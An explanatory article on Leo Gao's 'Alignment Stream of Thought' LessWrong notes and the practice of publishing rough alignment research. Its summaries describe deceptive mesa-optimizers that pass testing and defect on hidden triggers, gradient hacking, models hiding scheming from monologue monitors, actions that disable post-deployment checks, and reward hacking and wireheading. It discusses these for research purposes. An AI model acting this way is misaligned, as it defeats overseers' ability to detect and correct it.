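# Leo Gao's Alignment Stream of Thought posts and the sharing of unfinished alignment research

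## Who Leo Gao is and what the [ASoT] series was

*Alignment Stream of Thought*, or [ASoT], is a series of ten posts about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people want from them. The researcher Leo Gao began publishing the series on the web forum LessWrong in March 2022. The posts are rough notes that Gao put online while still unsure of the conclusions, and most have the prefix "[ASoT]" as a warning. They contain arguments rather than experiments, on subjects such as how to get a model to report truthfully what it knows and how a trained model might come to pursue a goal of its own.

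The series is short. By the forum's estimates, the first eight posts take 28 minutes to read in total. At least two other people started series of the same name and credited Gao. One ended the introduction to a second *Alignment Stream of Thought* with the words "Inspired by Leo Gao". The other described a third, *Alignment stream of thought*, as like Gao's but with lower-quality posts.

Gao co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that formed on Discord in 2020 and set out to build open counterparts to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Gao was the first author of *The Pile* (2020), which describes the 825-gibibyte text collection the group used to train its models. Gao's best-known papers since then come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model optimizes hard against an imperfect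 stand-in for human judgment. The stand-in's score keeps climbing, while the quality it should track rises and then falls. Gao has since worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues trained a second network to break GPT-4's internal activity into millions of features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models with nearly all their connections fixed at zero, so that researchers could trace the few that remained.

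The overoptimization paper came out in October 2022, about half a year after the first [ASoT] note. The notes are a very different kind of writing from Gao's papers.

### LessWrong in 2022

LessWrong's original focus was rationality rather than AI research. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 as a community blog on "refining the art of human rationality". Yudkowsky had been writing at Overcoming Bias, a group blog shared with Robin Hanson, since late 2006. LessWrong took over those posts and organized them into "sequences", which are collections of posts on a theme, meant to be read in order. Any member can now gather posts into a sequence with its own title page and introduction, and Gao's series is one of these.

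By 2022 AI had become one of the forum's main subjects. The archive of LessWrong (2022) lists fifty posts between the evening of March 25 and the evening of March 30, and judging by their titles, about twenty concern AI. The rest cover subjects such as long COVID, insomnia, the war in Ukraine and veganism. Gao's first five notes appeared during the same period.

Members vote posts up or down, and the site displays the net result as points, which can be negative. A vote from a member with a long record of well-received writing counts for more than a newcomer's, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30 people upvoted the post. Votes also help decide how long a post stays visible on the front page before newer ones replace it.

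The Alignment Forum is a site linked to LessWrong and devoted solely to alignment research. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Several of Gao's notes appeared on both sites. Outsiders might take the Alignment Forum for something close to a journal, so labeling a rough note in its title matters more there than it would on a personal blog.

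Judging by the forum's reading-time estimates, Gao's first five notes were mostly shorter than a typical alignment post. They took three, two, four, seven and two minutes. Among the neighboring posts, Jacob Hilton's request for research on checking factual accuracy took six minutes, Abram Demski's post on the computational difficulty of one alignment problem took seven, and John Wentworth's explanation of why anyone should study the foundations of agency took eight. A post about improving on the best existing answers to the problem Demski discussed took 15 minutes, and one chapter of Steven Byrnes's introduction to the safety of brain-like AI took 21.

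The forum already had short posts, though. In the same five days, Chris van Merwijk suggested a "Manhattan project" for aligned AI in a two-minute post, and Nathan Helm-Burger posted a one-minute progress report. Neither title had a special label. The forum had no minimum length and no referees, so writers relied mostly on their own sense of what was good enough to post, together with the prospect of critical comments. In the introduction to *Alignment Stream of Thought*, Gao describes the usual practice as thinking things "all the way through" and then posting "something polished". The new series dropped that requirement, which is largely why its posts were short.

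### The format

The "[ASoT]" label in the title is the most visible part of the format. It appears wherever the title does, including the front page, archive listings and other people's links, so readers see it before deciding whether to click. Those who haven't seen it before won't know what it means until someone spells it out.

The early notes therefore open with an "Editor's note" in which Gao, who is both editor and author, describes experimenting with "a lower quality threshold for just posting things" while still confused and not confident about the conclusions. Gao pasted the same sentence into one note after another, and the seventh, posted four weeks after the first, opened with a version that still called the practice an experiment. The warning covers the conclusions in general, so readers have to look at the hedges in the text itself to see which are the shakiest.

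Gao thanks people for discussions in some of the notes, including Peter Barnett and a person who goes by AI_WAIFU in the first, and two people named only as Kyle and Laria in the third. So Gao had discussed at least some of these thoughts before writing them down, and the posts were not quite the first drafts typed straight into the site that "stream of thought" suggests.

The second note ends with a line headed "Future Directions" that reads, in full, "empirical stuff testing natural abstractions, how do we do science better". A research paper would spend a paragraph on each of those and explain that "natural abstractions" refers to the idea that different minds, human or artificial, may divide the world into much the same concepts. Gao's line is closer to a reminder on a notepad, although a reader who knows the subject could still get a project idea from it.

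The format changed as the series went on. The seventh note has a summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") above the disclaimer, and the tenth, *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, also begins with a summary, which has several paragraphs and a footnote. Such summaries take some effort, since the writer must know what the post claims. Both notes are still tentative, but Gao had evidently begun to spend more time helping the reader.

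The sequence's page opens with an "epistemic status", a line LessWrong authors customarily use to state how confident they are and how much work went into a post. Gao's is "statements dreamed up by the utterly Deranged". The phrase, including the odd capital, comes from a family of internet jokes that began with a mock poster telling people to stop doing mathematics. Readers can learn from it only that Gao does not want to be taken too seriously. The useful information is in the three short paragraphs below it.

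In those paragraphs, Gao warns that anything in the sequence is at "even greater risk than usual" of becoming obsolete or losing its author's endorsement. "Than usual" implies that Gao does not treat the polished posts as permanent either. People who cite a note or build on it therefore cannot assume that Gao still holds the view a year later. Gao also warns that the notes will be harder to follow than the usual posts, because less effort went into explaining the background. This mainly affects newcomers, since a researcher already working on the same problem would hardly notice the difference.

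Gao also hoped to eventually write a distillation (a clear, self-contained account) of "the important insights" in the sequence "once I'm less confused", but gave no date. Distillation was a recognized activity on the forum by then, and the results of a distillation contest went up on the same day in July 2022 as Gao's eighth note (LessWrong, 2022). Until a distillation existed, the notes were the only version of the ideas, and readers had to pick out the important insights on their own.

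### The ten posts

The posts below follow the order of the *Alignment Stream of Thought* sequence page. Their points and comment counts may have changed since they were recorded.

| No. | Title | Date | Points | Comments | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ASoT] Observations about ELK | March 26, 2022 | 34 | 0 | 3 min |
| 2 | [ASoT] Some ways ELK could still be solvable in practice | March 27, 2022 | 26 | 1 | 2 min |
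| 3 | [ASoT] Searching for consequentialist structure | March 27, 2022 | 26 | 2 | 4 min |
| 4 | [ASoT] Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization | March 28, 2022 | 24 | 5 | 7 min |
| 5 | [ASoT] Some thoughts about LM monologue limitations and ELK | March 30, 2022 | 10 | 0 | 2 min |
| 6 | [ASoT] Some thoughts about imperfect world modeling | April 7, 2022 | 7 | 0 | 4 min |
| 7 | [ASoT] Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers | April 23, 2022 | 38 | 2 | 4 min |
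| 8 | Humans Reflecting on HRH | July 29, 2022 | 27 | 4 | 2 min |
| 9 | Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | [ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions | – | – | – | – |

Even the titles use terms that a reader may not know, which fits the warning about missing background. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem in a long report in December 2021 and then offered prizes for solutions, which is why other people's ELK posts surround Gao's in the March listing. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained for, and a deceptive one would hide the difference. "LM monologue" refers to a language model writing out its reasoning before it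 answers. Wireheading is when a system gets hold of its reward signal directly without doing what the reward was for. HRH is a recursive acronym (its letters stand for the words of the title, which contains HRH again) and plays on HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", an older thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Gao published the series unevenly, with a burst of notes in late March and a handful of later posts. The first note went up at 12:42 a.m. on March 26, apparently in Coordinated Universal Time, which would make it the evening of March 25 in North America. The second followed about a day later, and the fifth appeared within five days of the first. The sixth came eight days after the fifth, the seventh 16 days after that, and the eighth after another 97 days.

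The end of the series is harder to date. The first eight posts are listed in order of publication, so the last two presumably came after July 29, 2022, but their place in the list is the only evidence for that. A later post on the same subject as the ninth, *clarifying wireheading terminology*, refers back to it in a "see also" line.

Posts eight and nine lack the prefix, and Gao does not explain why in the introduction. Both are part of the sequence, so its warnings apply to them, but someone who saw "Humans Reflecting on HRH" in a list of recent posts could not have known that from the title.

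Gao's eight posts with known figures have modest scores, from 7 to 38 points, and 14 comments in total, with none on three of the posts. Wentworth's post, published less than two hours before Gao's first, has 306 points and 58 comments, but the comparison is harsh because Wentworth was writing for a wide audience. Narrower posts on ELK from the same days did about as well as Gao's or a little better: Demski's has 46 points, the 15-minute one 23, and a contest entry by the user Vaniver 10. Judging by these numbers, readers did not obviously penalize Gao's notes for being rough, but the notes were not especially popular either.

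Timing also makes the scores hard to compare. The sixth note, on imperfect world modeling, scored lowest. It appeared in early April 2022, when LessWrong was crowded, and the site's archive lists fifty posts in about 38 hours, roughly three times the rate of late March. The seventh note scored highest. It appeared in late April, when the archive lists fifty posts in a little over three days, and it was also the note with a summary at the top. Eight posts are too few to separate the effect of the summary from the effects of the posting rate and the subject.

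## What the notes argue and how the ideas changed

Gao's first two notes are about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and several later ones return to it. In the standard setup, a model called the *predictor* forecasts what a set of cameras will show, and a *reporter* answers questions about what the predictor has learned. To forecast well, the predictor may have to learn facts that the people watching the cameras don't know. People can grade the reporter only on questions they can settle for themselves, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has represented into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the cameras would believe, which differs from the direct translator's answer only when that person is wrong.

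*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a language model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe, and that says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

*ELK shaving*, a skeptical forum post, questioned whether the problem deserved so much attention. Its title plays on "yak shaving", slang for an endless series of small chores that come before the real task. The post predicted that a smart enough AI would ignore whatever constraints people thought up. A commenter replied that ELK was "far more general than the exposition might lead one to believe". Gao's notes fit the commenter's view better, since they describe problems that don't look like ELK at first but keep turning into it.

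### Human concepts inside a model

In the second note, Gao assumes that no method solves ELK for every possible model. He gives two reasons it might still be solvable for the models people actually build.

One reason training might find the direct translator is the natural abstractions hypothesis, which Wentworth put forward. If a model's concepts are close to ours, the translator can be simple, which makes training more likely to find it. Language models look like a good case, because human concepts are built into the language they learn from.

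Gao had been "a lot more optimistic" about this before. The doubt comes from thinking about a perfect predictor, which would simulate every air molecule and have no use for a concept like "tree". So even if models' concepts become more human as the models grow, the trend must reverse at some size, and dangerous models might be larger than that. Gao wanted experiments on this but worried that someone would overclaim the results, since an encouraging trend in small models could still reverse in larger ones. But the perfect predictor is weak evidence about real models, because no computer could run that simulation, and a model with limited computing power has to summarize the world somehow.

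The other reason is that "doing science" might take little work. In ELK discussions this means people improving their own understanding until they can judge the model's claims for themselves. If they could do that at any scale without much extra work, ELK would only save effort. Gao compares ELK in that case to reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict human ratings so that people don't have to provide every rating themselves. Gao was not very hopeful about existing methods of doing science, but added that this opinion was "not based on very much thought".

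Gao later found that the hope about shared concepts had two parts. In an update to the fifth note, Gao credits a discussion with Kyle for the point that a model can apply human concepts correctly in new situations even if its internal workings are so tangled that translating them takes a lot of resources. Such a model could behave well even without an efficient translator.

The tenth note, *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, has a better argument for the same doubt. People use some mental procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and learning this procedure helps a model predict human text. But the procedure gives the wrong answer for a good enough fake tree. People are trying to point to something more like the answer they would reach after studying biology for as long as it took, which is much less useful for predicting what they write. Gao isn't sure this answer is well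 defined, since the studying might never converge on one.

Gao says that "a long time ago" it seemed likely that language models would learn human values from text, and that people would then only have to point the system at those values. By the tenth note, Gao expected the model to learn how people judge things, including their mistakes. A system that maximized those judgments would produce things that look good to people.

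Gao also takes up a counterargument from Collin Burns, another alignment researcher. Burns argued that a list of correct answers to questions people could not yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would be enough to pick out the direct translator, so the translator must have a fairly short description. Gao accepts this but doesn't find it very comforting, because the statement of a hard problem also describes its solution, in a sense, and finding the solution can still take an enormous amount of computation.

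A commenter on the post suggested that a model trained on live feedback from a person who wants a tree cut down would have to learn about real trees. The reply was that this person could still be fooled, for instance by a papier-mâché replacement. Gao nevertheless places "a sizeable chunk of my remaining optimism" in the chance that some concepts are universal.

### Why a weaker agent may not be safer

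The third note moves from what a model knows to what it does. Gao takes the form of the argument from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that anything that arrives at the truth must be doing something like Bayesian reasoning (adjusting its beliefs to fit the evidence), however inefficiently. Gao suggests that consequentialism has the same role in reaching goals. The word does not refer to the moral theory here. It means the ability to reach a goal from many different starting points. The argument has four steps:

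1. Any given goal takes some minimum amount of consequentialism, and no design can get around it.
2. Being good at consequentialism brings instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining power.
3. For some very hard tasks, even the minimum is dangerous. Gao's example is a "pivotal action", a step drastic enough to keep other people's unsafe AI from causing a catastrophe.
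4. For those tasks, making the agent weaker is no solution, because an agent weak enough to be safe would also fail.

Gao illustrates this with an apple that costs $1. A plan must collect at least $1 to buy it. Plans that collect $100 are more dangerous, but if collecting even $1 is too dangerous, limiting a $100-collecting agent to $1 offers little comfort.

Gao supports the second step by imagining all the plans that would reach a goal. Good plans keep working when things go wrong. People want a plan that survives every disturbance except their own attempt to stop it, but such plans are unnatural and make up a tiny share of all the plans that would work. Other plans only appear to let people intervene, and these are hard to distinguish from plans that actually do. Gao adds that if people cripple an AI badly enough, most of its successful plans may begin with building an AI that isn't crippled.

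The argument depends most on its third step, which Gao mainly attributes to Yudkowsky instead of arguing for it. If a task needs less consequentialism than people can safely allow, then a weaker agent is safer after all. Gao recognizes this and suggests working out how much consequentialism tasks need and how much is safe.

Gao then applies the argument to "tool AI", the proposal to build systems that only answer questions or suggest plans and leave people to act. He treats the person and the tool together as one agent, which still needs the minimum amount of consequentialism to reach its goal. The person vets the plans, but "I can't see anything going wrong with this" is a much weaker standard than "nothing will go wrong with this". A tool that searches hard for plans that meet the weaker standard will tend to find ones whose faults the person can't see. This can happen without any ill intent,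 and a deceptive tool could also choose its answers to manipulate the person.

How bad this is depends on how many of the plans that look fine are actually fine. Gao thinks it highly likely that there is a large gap between the plans that look fine and those that are, but says the gap could be small because making a harmful plan look useful might take a lot of optimization. Gao concludes that the central difficulty is picking plans with extremely high precision, so that people accept no dangerous ones even if they reject some safe ones.

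### Hidden goals and the limits of testing

The fourth note covers models that have the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term "mesa-optimization". A mesa-optimizer's own goal is the mesa-objective, and the goal its developers trained it on is the base objective. Getting the two to match is *inner alignment*, while choosing a good base objective is *outer alignment*. Gao assumes for most of the note that the base objective is fine. A deceptive mesa-optimizer behaves well during testing so that people won't change it, then pursues its own goal after deployment.

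Trying every possible input would rule this out, but there are far too many, so developers use red teaming, a search for inputs that bring out bad behavior. Gao calls this "fundamentally doomed" on its own, because the real world, and especially the future, will contain things that no tester could predict or simulate. The model could use any of them to recognize that it is no longer being tested.

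The standard example, from Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Multiplying two primes to check an answer is easy, but finding the primes is extremely hard. If a model behaves well until it sees the correct factors and badly from then on, even a tester who understood the model perfectly couldn't produce an input that triggers the bad behavior.

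According to Cook's *New RSA number factored*, RSA-2048 was still unfactored in early September 2026, and the largest RSA number anyone had factored was the 862-bit RSA-260. Later that month, PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reported that the 896-bit RSA-896 had been factored. These results illustrate Christiano's point, because no tester could have produced the factors of RSA-260 in March 2022, but since September 2026 a deployed model could come across them.

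Gao also thinks that penalties can make things worse. When testers catch and penalize deceptive behavior, training can remove the penalty either by making the model stop deceiving or by limiting its deception to inputs the testers don't cover. Gao thinks the second is more likely if the model can influence its own training to preserve its goal, which alignment researchers call gradient hacking. It is also more likely if goals that lead to deception are easier to learn than honest ones, as they may be when the base objective is as complicated as human values. Gao gives both conditions "a pretty good chance" of being true, but offers no experiment for either.

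All of this concerns testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs, so one commenter proposed letting the adversary, the system that looks for bad behavior, make limited changes to the model's internals. If the model contains a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", a small edit could turn it into "do bad", and testers could then see the bad behavior. The idea relies on deceptive models needing smaller changes than aligned models to become openly hostile. The commenter noted a possible problem, which is that an aligned model might have a similar-looking circuit for predicting what a hostile opponent would do.

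The reply was that the edit might not be small. A model could implement the same rule in an arbitrarily obscure way, and checking whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general. Another difficulty raised in the comments was that the adversary might report that the model misbehaves under some condition without knowing whether the condition can ever occur. The example was an input whose SHA-512 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such an input exists but have not proved it.

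These replies show that editing the internals cannot guarantee safety, but the proposal might still work on real models because ordinary training might not produce such well-hidden rules.

### Penalizing what a model writes

In the fifth note, Gao applies the hiding argument to language models' monologues. People often decide first and find reasons afterwards, so a model that imitates them may do the same, even if the reasons come first on the page. A model could also store information in the text in a way unrelated to what the words mean. If developers use the monologue to catch scheming, any pressure against what they find rewards a model for writing a harmless-looking monologue and then taking the same bad action. Gao says this pressure includes rejecting a model or an action because of the monologue.

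Google described something similar more than four years later, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

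As Gao roughly expected, the penalty changed what the model wrote more than what it did. But Gao was describing a model that already has a hidden goal and something to gain from concealing it. The Google result can occur without such a goal, because training favors whatever avoids the penalty. The incentive therefore looks more general than Gao's example, but the result is little evidence for deceptive mesa-optimizers. Google could also count the unmentioned shortcuts, so it had another way to detect them, whereas in the fourth note Gao fears behavior that no test would reveal.

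### Actions nobody can check

The second half of the fourth note starts from the idea that, if testing before deployment isn't enough, developers could keep checking afterwards by simulating each action the model proposes and blocking the harmful ones. This would stop a model that simply misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because by then the overseers have the factors too and can include them in the simulation. But it wouldn't stop an earlier action that disables the check, which would look harmless because the simulation can't show what would happen if the factors appeared later.

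Gao first presented this as a kind of deception by a mesa-optimizer, but retracted that in an update and described it as "a more general problem with training consequentialist systems". As the note had already explained, overseers need to know an action's consequences to know whether they want it, and they often don't know them, even in situations the model was trained on. The problem would also arise with a model that has no hidden goal.

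The sixth note follows up on this problem with a test in which a dummy AI replaces the real one in a simulation and attacks when it sees a phrase such as "chariots chariots". The overseers simulate the proposed action, then show the dummy the phrase and check whether the safeguard still holds. As a counterexample, Gao suggests that the AI might propose building a complicated machine that nobody understands. The safeguard would pass the test, but the machine could be triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. Insisting on understanding everything the AI builds would put the overseers back to doing science, and allowing no lasting changes to the world would make the AI useless.

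ELK would help here, because people could ask the model whether an action leaves the world vulnerable. Gao at first thought this might not be enough, because even a weak optimizer, such as one that generates several actions and takes the one with the highest score, could stumble into a vulnerable state without representing the danger anywhere. In a later update, Gao withdraws this too, because the system needs some model of the actions' consequences to score them well, which gives ELK something to elicit. The update mentions a "possible forthcoming post" and leaves the original paragraph in place. Gao ends the note still confused about how much weak optimization matters.

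### Goals without search

The seventh note, *[ASoT] Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers*, connects the third and fourth. Gao now uses "mesa-optimizer" only for models that search internally, by generating and comparing options. A consequentialist model is any model that reliably steers the world towards a goal, whatever happens inside it. One example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Without tree search, the network still steers games towards a win while its opponent tries to prevent it. Even a huge table listing the best response to every situation would count.

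Gao argues that the danger comes from competently pursuing the wrong goal, and that search is only one way to do that. Many heuristics (rules of thumb) together might also do it. Gao suspects that GPT models search little or not at all, and that people don't search much either.

It is less clear how a model without search would come to deceive anyone, since it can't generate a new plan and check whether it would work. Gao suggests, without giving evidence, that it might learn deception from examples in its training data, or that the heuristics that make it effective might naturally extend to deception. Gao also keeps some of the old distinction between models that search and models that don't. Search is simpler to encode than a huge set of heuristics, so a training process that favors simplicity may still produce models that search. Heuristics may also break down more often in unfamiliar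 situations, which would make the model less competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

Gao had largely reinvented an existing idea. An update at the top of the note says that its idea is "basically the same" as "mesa-controllers", a term from another post.

### What people would want on reflection

The eighth note, *Humans Reflecting on HRH*, is about what goal to give an AI. One proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they had thought about it long and well enough. Some people doubt that any process of reflection could capture this. Gao answers with a construction in which, at step *n*, a person uses the reflection process *Rₙ* to improve the current statement of what people want, *Uₙ*. This produces a better statement, *Uₙ₊₁*, and a better process, *Rₙ₊₁*, for the next step.

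Gao claims that no process people can achieve does better than HRH, "up to constant factors", because if you could think of a better one, the version of you inside HRH could too, and would switch to it. The argument depends on that person recognizing the improvement, and an early mistake could make this less likely. Gao doesn't claim that the process must arrive at human values or settle on an answer, and lists how to build anything like it as an unsolved problem. One commenter objected to the assumption that the output should be a utility function (a scoring of outcomes), since people might think of something better on reflection.

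### Wireheading, twice

The ninth note, *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, replies to *Reward is not the optimization target*. The earlier post concerns reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy (the part that chooses actions) according to the reward its actions receive. The post argues that reward shapes an agent's motives without necessarily becoming one of them. For example, someone who eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward itself, but their motives could also develop in other ways.

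Gao agrees with the headline and extends the argument. If an agent's computer is part of the world the agent acts on, there is no single thing called "reward" for a policy to care about. A number in a memory register, a sensor and a transistor are each just another part of the world. Gao thinks wireheading can still happen, because policies that tamper with the register score highest. A powerful enough learning algorithm will therefore tend to select them, whether or not they "care about reward".

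Gao applies this to people, treating the brain's reward circuitry as the learning algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. In this analogy, most people don't want electrodes in their reward centers because the policy is capable enough to keep the learning algorithm from being exposed to such things. Addiction results when the policy fails to do so.

A commenter objected that a learning algorithm can reinforce only what the agent actually does, so a high score for tampering has no effect if the policy never tries it. The reply was that this assumes a weak algorithm, and that a stronger one could plan ahead and steer the policy towards rewards it hadn't discovered. So the disagreement is largely about what future training methods will be like.

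Gao's follow-up, *clarifying wireheading terminology*, is much shorter and mostly consists of four definitions.

| Term | What the agent does | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, or reward hacking | Gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend | Any setting |
| Reward function input tampering | Changes what the reward function sees, for example by altering a sensor | Wherever the reward function can't observe everything |
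| Reward function tampering | Changes the reward function itself | Only where the agent is part of its environment |
| Wireheading | Changes the reward signal directly, for example by setting the register | Only where the agent is part of its environment |

In the ninth note, Gao used "wireheading" for both tampering with sensors and setting the register. The follow-up gives these separate names, which makes it easier to say what went wrong in a particular case. It is a better reference, but it leaves out the argument about which policies training selects and the comparison with people, so readers who want to know why an agent would wirehead still need the rougher ninth note.

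One commenter would have grouped the last three of the new categories together, because an agent that uses its model of the world to judge its plans by their effects on the world would have no reason for any of them. For example, a robot that wants less trash would gain nothing by breaking the camera it uses to detect trash. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the agent has learned to value, which could include the tampering.

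## Why publish thinking before it is finished

In the introduction to *Alignment Stream of Thought*, Gao gives two reasons for starting the series, without an example of either. Gao had "lots of interesting thoughts" but didn't want to share them before working them out fully, and writing and posting often helped Gao make progress.

The first reason is mostly about readers, who get nothing from an idea that stays in a private file. The second is about the author, and it could hold even if hardly anyone read the posts. It also combines writing and posting, which may not help equally. Writing an argument down can expose a gap even if nobody else sees it, while posting it adds an audience and the chance of a reply. Gao doesn't say which of these made the difference.

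Other people hold back for similar reasons. One commenter on *Write cause you have something to say* was afraid to "dilute" an account with mediocre posts, and suggested letting authors mark their posts as first, second or third class, with the lower classes shown in smaller type. Gao's prefix serves much the same purpose without any change to the site.

Wentworth had proposed another way around the problem in *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (2021). He advised writers to describe what actually led them to a belief instead of looking for evidence to justify it. That account can be complete even when the question is still open, so the writing doesn't have to be rough.

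### The series by Jozdien and Mini

The LessWrong user Jozdien wrote one of the two later series, also called *Alignment Stream of Thought*. In its introduction, Jozdien complains mainly about spending far too much time editing, much of it "staring at a screen frowning at framings". Jozdien also had to squeeze new ideas that came up along the way into posts about something else, and smaller posts would give each idea its own place. Jozdien wanted to revise ideas quickly, too, and was willing to post some that might be "wrong in interesting ways".

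The series opened in December 2022, when Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, tried to explain an oddity in GPT-3. When asked whether bugs are real, one fine-tuned version of the model tended to give long, evasive answers with very high confidence. The original version was not very confident in its answers. Jozdien proposed that a language model learns what kind of world its training text comes from. OpenAI had trained the later version further on polite, uncontroversial text, so it wrote as if it came from a world where people always talk that way. The extra text also strongly influenced the model, which narrowed the range of worlds it would imitate. Jozdien called one part of the argument, about how the model generates random numbers, "slightly shaky (even under the standards of an ASoT)".

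Six of the post's eight comments are about the label. A reader, Kenoubi, knew "ASoT" only as the name of Armin van Buuren's radio show *A State of Trance* and asked what it meant. Jozdien had planned to wait for a second post before making a sequence page, but made one straight away. Gao's first note was more than eight months old by then, so the label was evidently still not widely known on the forum.

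In the second post, Jozdien argues that a model's written reasoning shows how a simulated character behaves, not how the model computes its answer. All three comments address this argument. One commenter objected that models do better on some tasks when they write out their reasoning than when people fine-tune them to answer directly, so the text must help produce the answer. Jozdien had mentioned wanting to write another post in the same style, about the model's hierarchy of abstractions, but the sequence page lists only these two.

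Ulisse Mini was already using the label in November 2022. Mini explains in the introduction to *Alignment stream of thought* that it's useful to have a write-up of an idea to link to, even if the idea reaches a dead end or its author isn't optimistic about it. Mini has five dated posts with the prefix and wrote at least two others.

| Author | Title, without the prefix | Date | Points | Comments |
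|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior | December 2, 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| Jozdien | Simulators show us behavioural properties by default | – | 36 | 3 |
| Mini | Thoughts on GPT-N | – | – | – |
| Mini | Instrumental convergence is useful | – | – | – |
| Mini | Reflectivity in Narrow AI | November 21, 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| Mini | Probability Infects Concepts it Touches | December 7, 2022 | 10 | 4 |
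| Mini | Natural abstractions and AlphaZero | December 10, 2022 | 33 | 1 |
| Mini | Policy Trajectory Visualization | February 7, 2023 | 9 | 2 |
| Mini | GPT2 Steering & The Tuned Lens | July 1, 2023 | 23 | 0 |

The most popular of Mini's dated posts, *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* (2022), takes about a minute to read. In it, Mini recommends a paper on what DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned about chess. AlphaZero trained without any human games, so it is a reasonable test of the idea that different minds arrive at similar concepts. The researchers used simple linear models to search the network for features that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. They also fitted AlphaZero's judgments of positions to features that people understand, and roughly recovered the piece values that beginners learn: nine for a queen, five for a rook, three each for a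 bishop and a knight, and one for a pawn.

Mini adds in a footnote that this "isn't that surprising", because chess is something of a toy example, and admits to reading one group of results less closely. The note recommends the paper and explains why, without making a new argument, and it bears directly on the doubts about shared concepts in Gao's second note. A polished version would probably have been a full review of the paper, which Mini might never have written.

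The label doesn't seem to have affected the score much. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists Mini's note and two short, unlabeled posts that Charlie Steiner published a few days earlier. Steiner's posts, which take one and three minutes to read, have 37 and 31 points, and Mini's has 33. The page also gives some support to Mini's argument about links, since anyone reading up on natural abstractions can find the note there. A later post, *The Compleat Cybornaut*, links to Jozdien's first post. Neither case shows that readers who followed the links got much out of the posts.

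People who publish failed ideas usually hope to save others from trying them again. But in *Writing*, Daniel Tan argues that people shouldn't normally drop a project because someone else may be doing it, partly because they "often learn a lot from doing the thing anyway". If so, a published dead end saves less work than it seems to, although a reader can still check it before spending a month on the same idea.

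Gao, Jozdien and Mini are the only people known to have run a series under this name, and all three had started by the end of 2022.

### Rough work without the label

Other alignment researchers published unfinished work without using the prefix. In March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted a review of some of Wentworth's research, which he called "rough and incomplete" in the title. Soares had studied the work the year before and hoped to write something better, but he lowered his standard because he wasn't getting it written. Part of the post is a pasted chat log.

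Despite the roughness, Soares made a specific criticism. Wentworth had a theorem meant to help explain which facts about one part of a system still matter far away, and so which concepts any mind would find useful. Soares found that it worked only with infinitely many variables, and couldn't see how it applied to something like windows, of which there are finitely many. Soares thought someone could probably repair the theorem and wanted to see it done.

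Most people couldn't see the objection for about a year while the draft sat unpublished. By the time it came out, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had published a 45-minute critique of the same research program, which Soares considered better overall. Soares posted the rough review anyway because it added a few points. Its score on LessWrong is 175, compared with 246 for the longer critique, though Soares was well known and that may have raised the review's score.

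In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes a problem similar to the one Mini describes. Shah often wanted to refer to a simple but important idea during a discussion and found that nobody had written it up. Shah had been letting such ideas "be forgotten", but began collecting them as comments on the shortform page, which is a place for one user's brief thoughts. Other people were free to turn them into posts.

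Daniel Filan used the same kind of page, *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, to ask for criticism of an outline for a blog post on making AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe. Nobody can sue a company after an AI takeover, so the proposal is to sue over smaller disasters and set extra damages according to how close the company came to causing a takeover. Filan hoped readers would either adopt the policy or point out a flaw, and doubted that fleshing out the text would "add a ton of information".

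One reply objected that a company can't pay more than it has, so its shareholders may still favor a gamble that could either triple the company's value or leave it with an enormous liability. The discussion then turned to compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to charge reckless companies more. But Filan's outline already included a reminder to "also mention" insurance. A fuller draft might have dealt with the objection in advance, so some feedback on a rough post may address gaps its author already knows about.

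Philosophers also circulate drafts for comment, and some do it on these forums. Gallow (2023) posted a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, to the Alignment Forum and said the purpose was to get feedback. The post included an abstract and a PDF, which makes it closer to an academic working paper than to Gao's notes.

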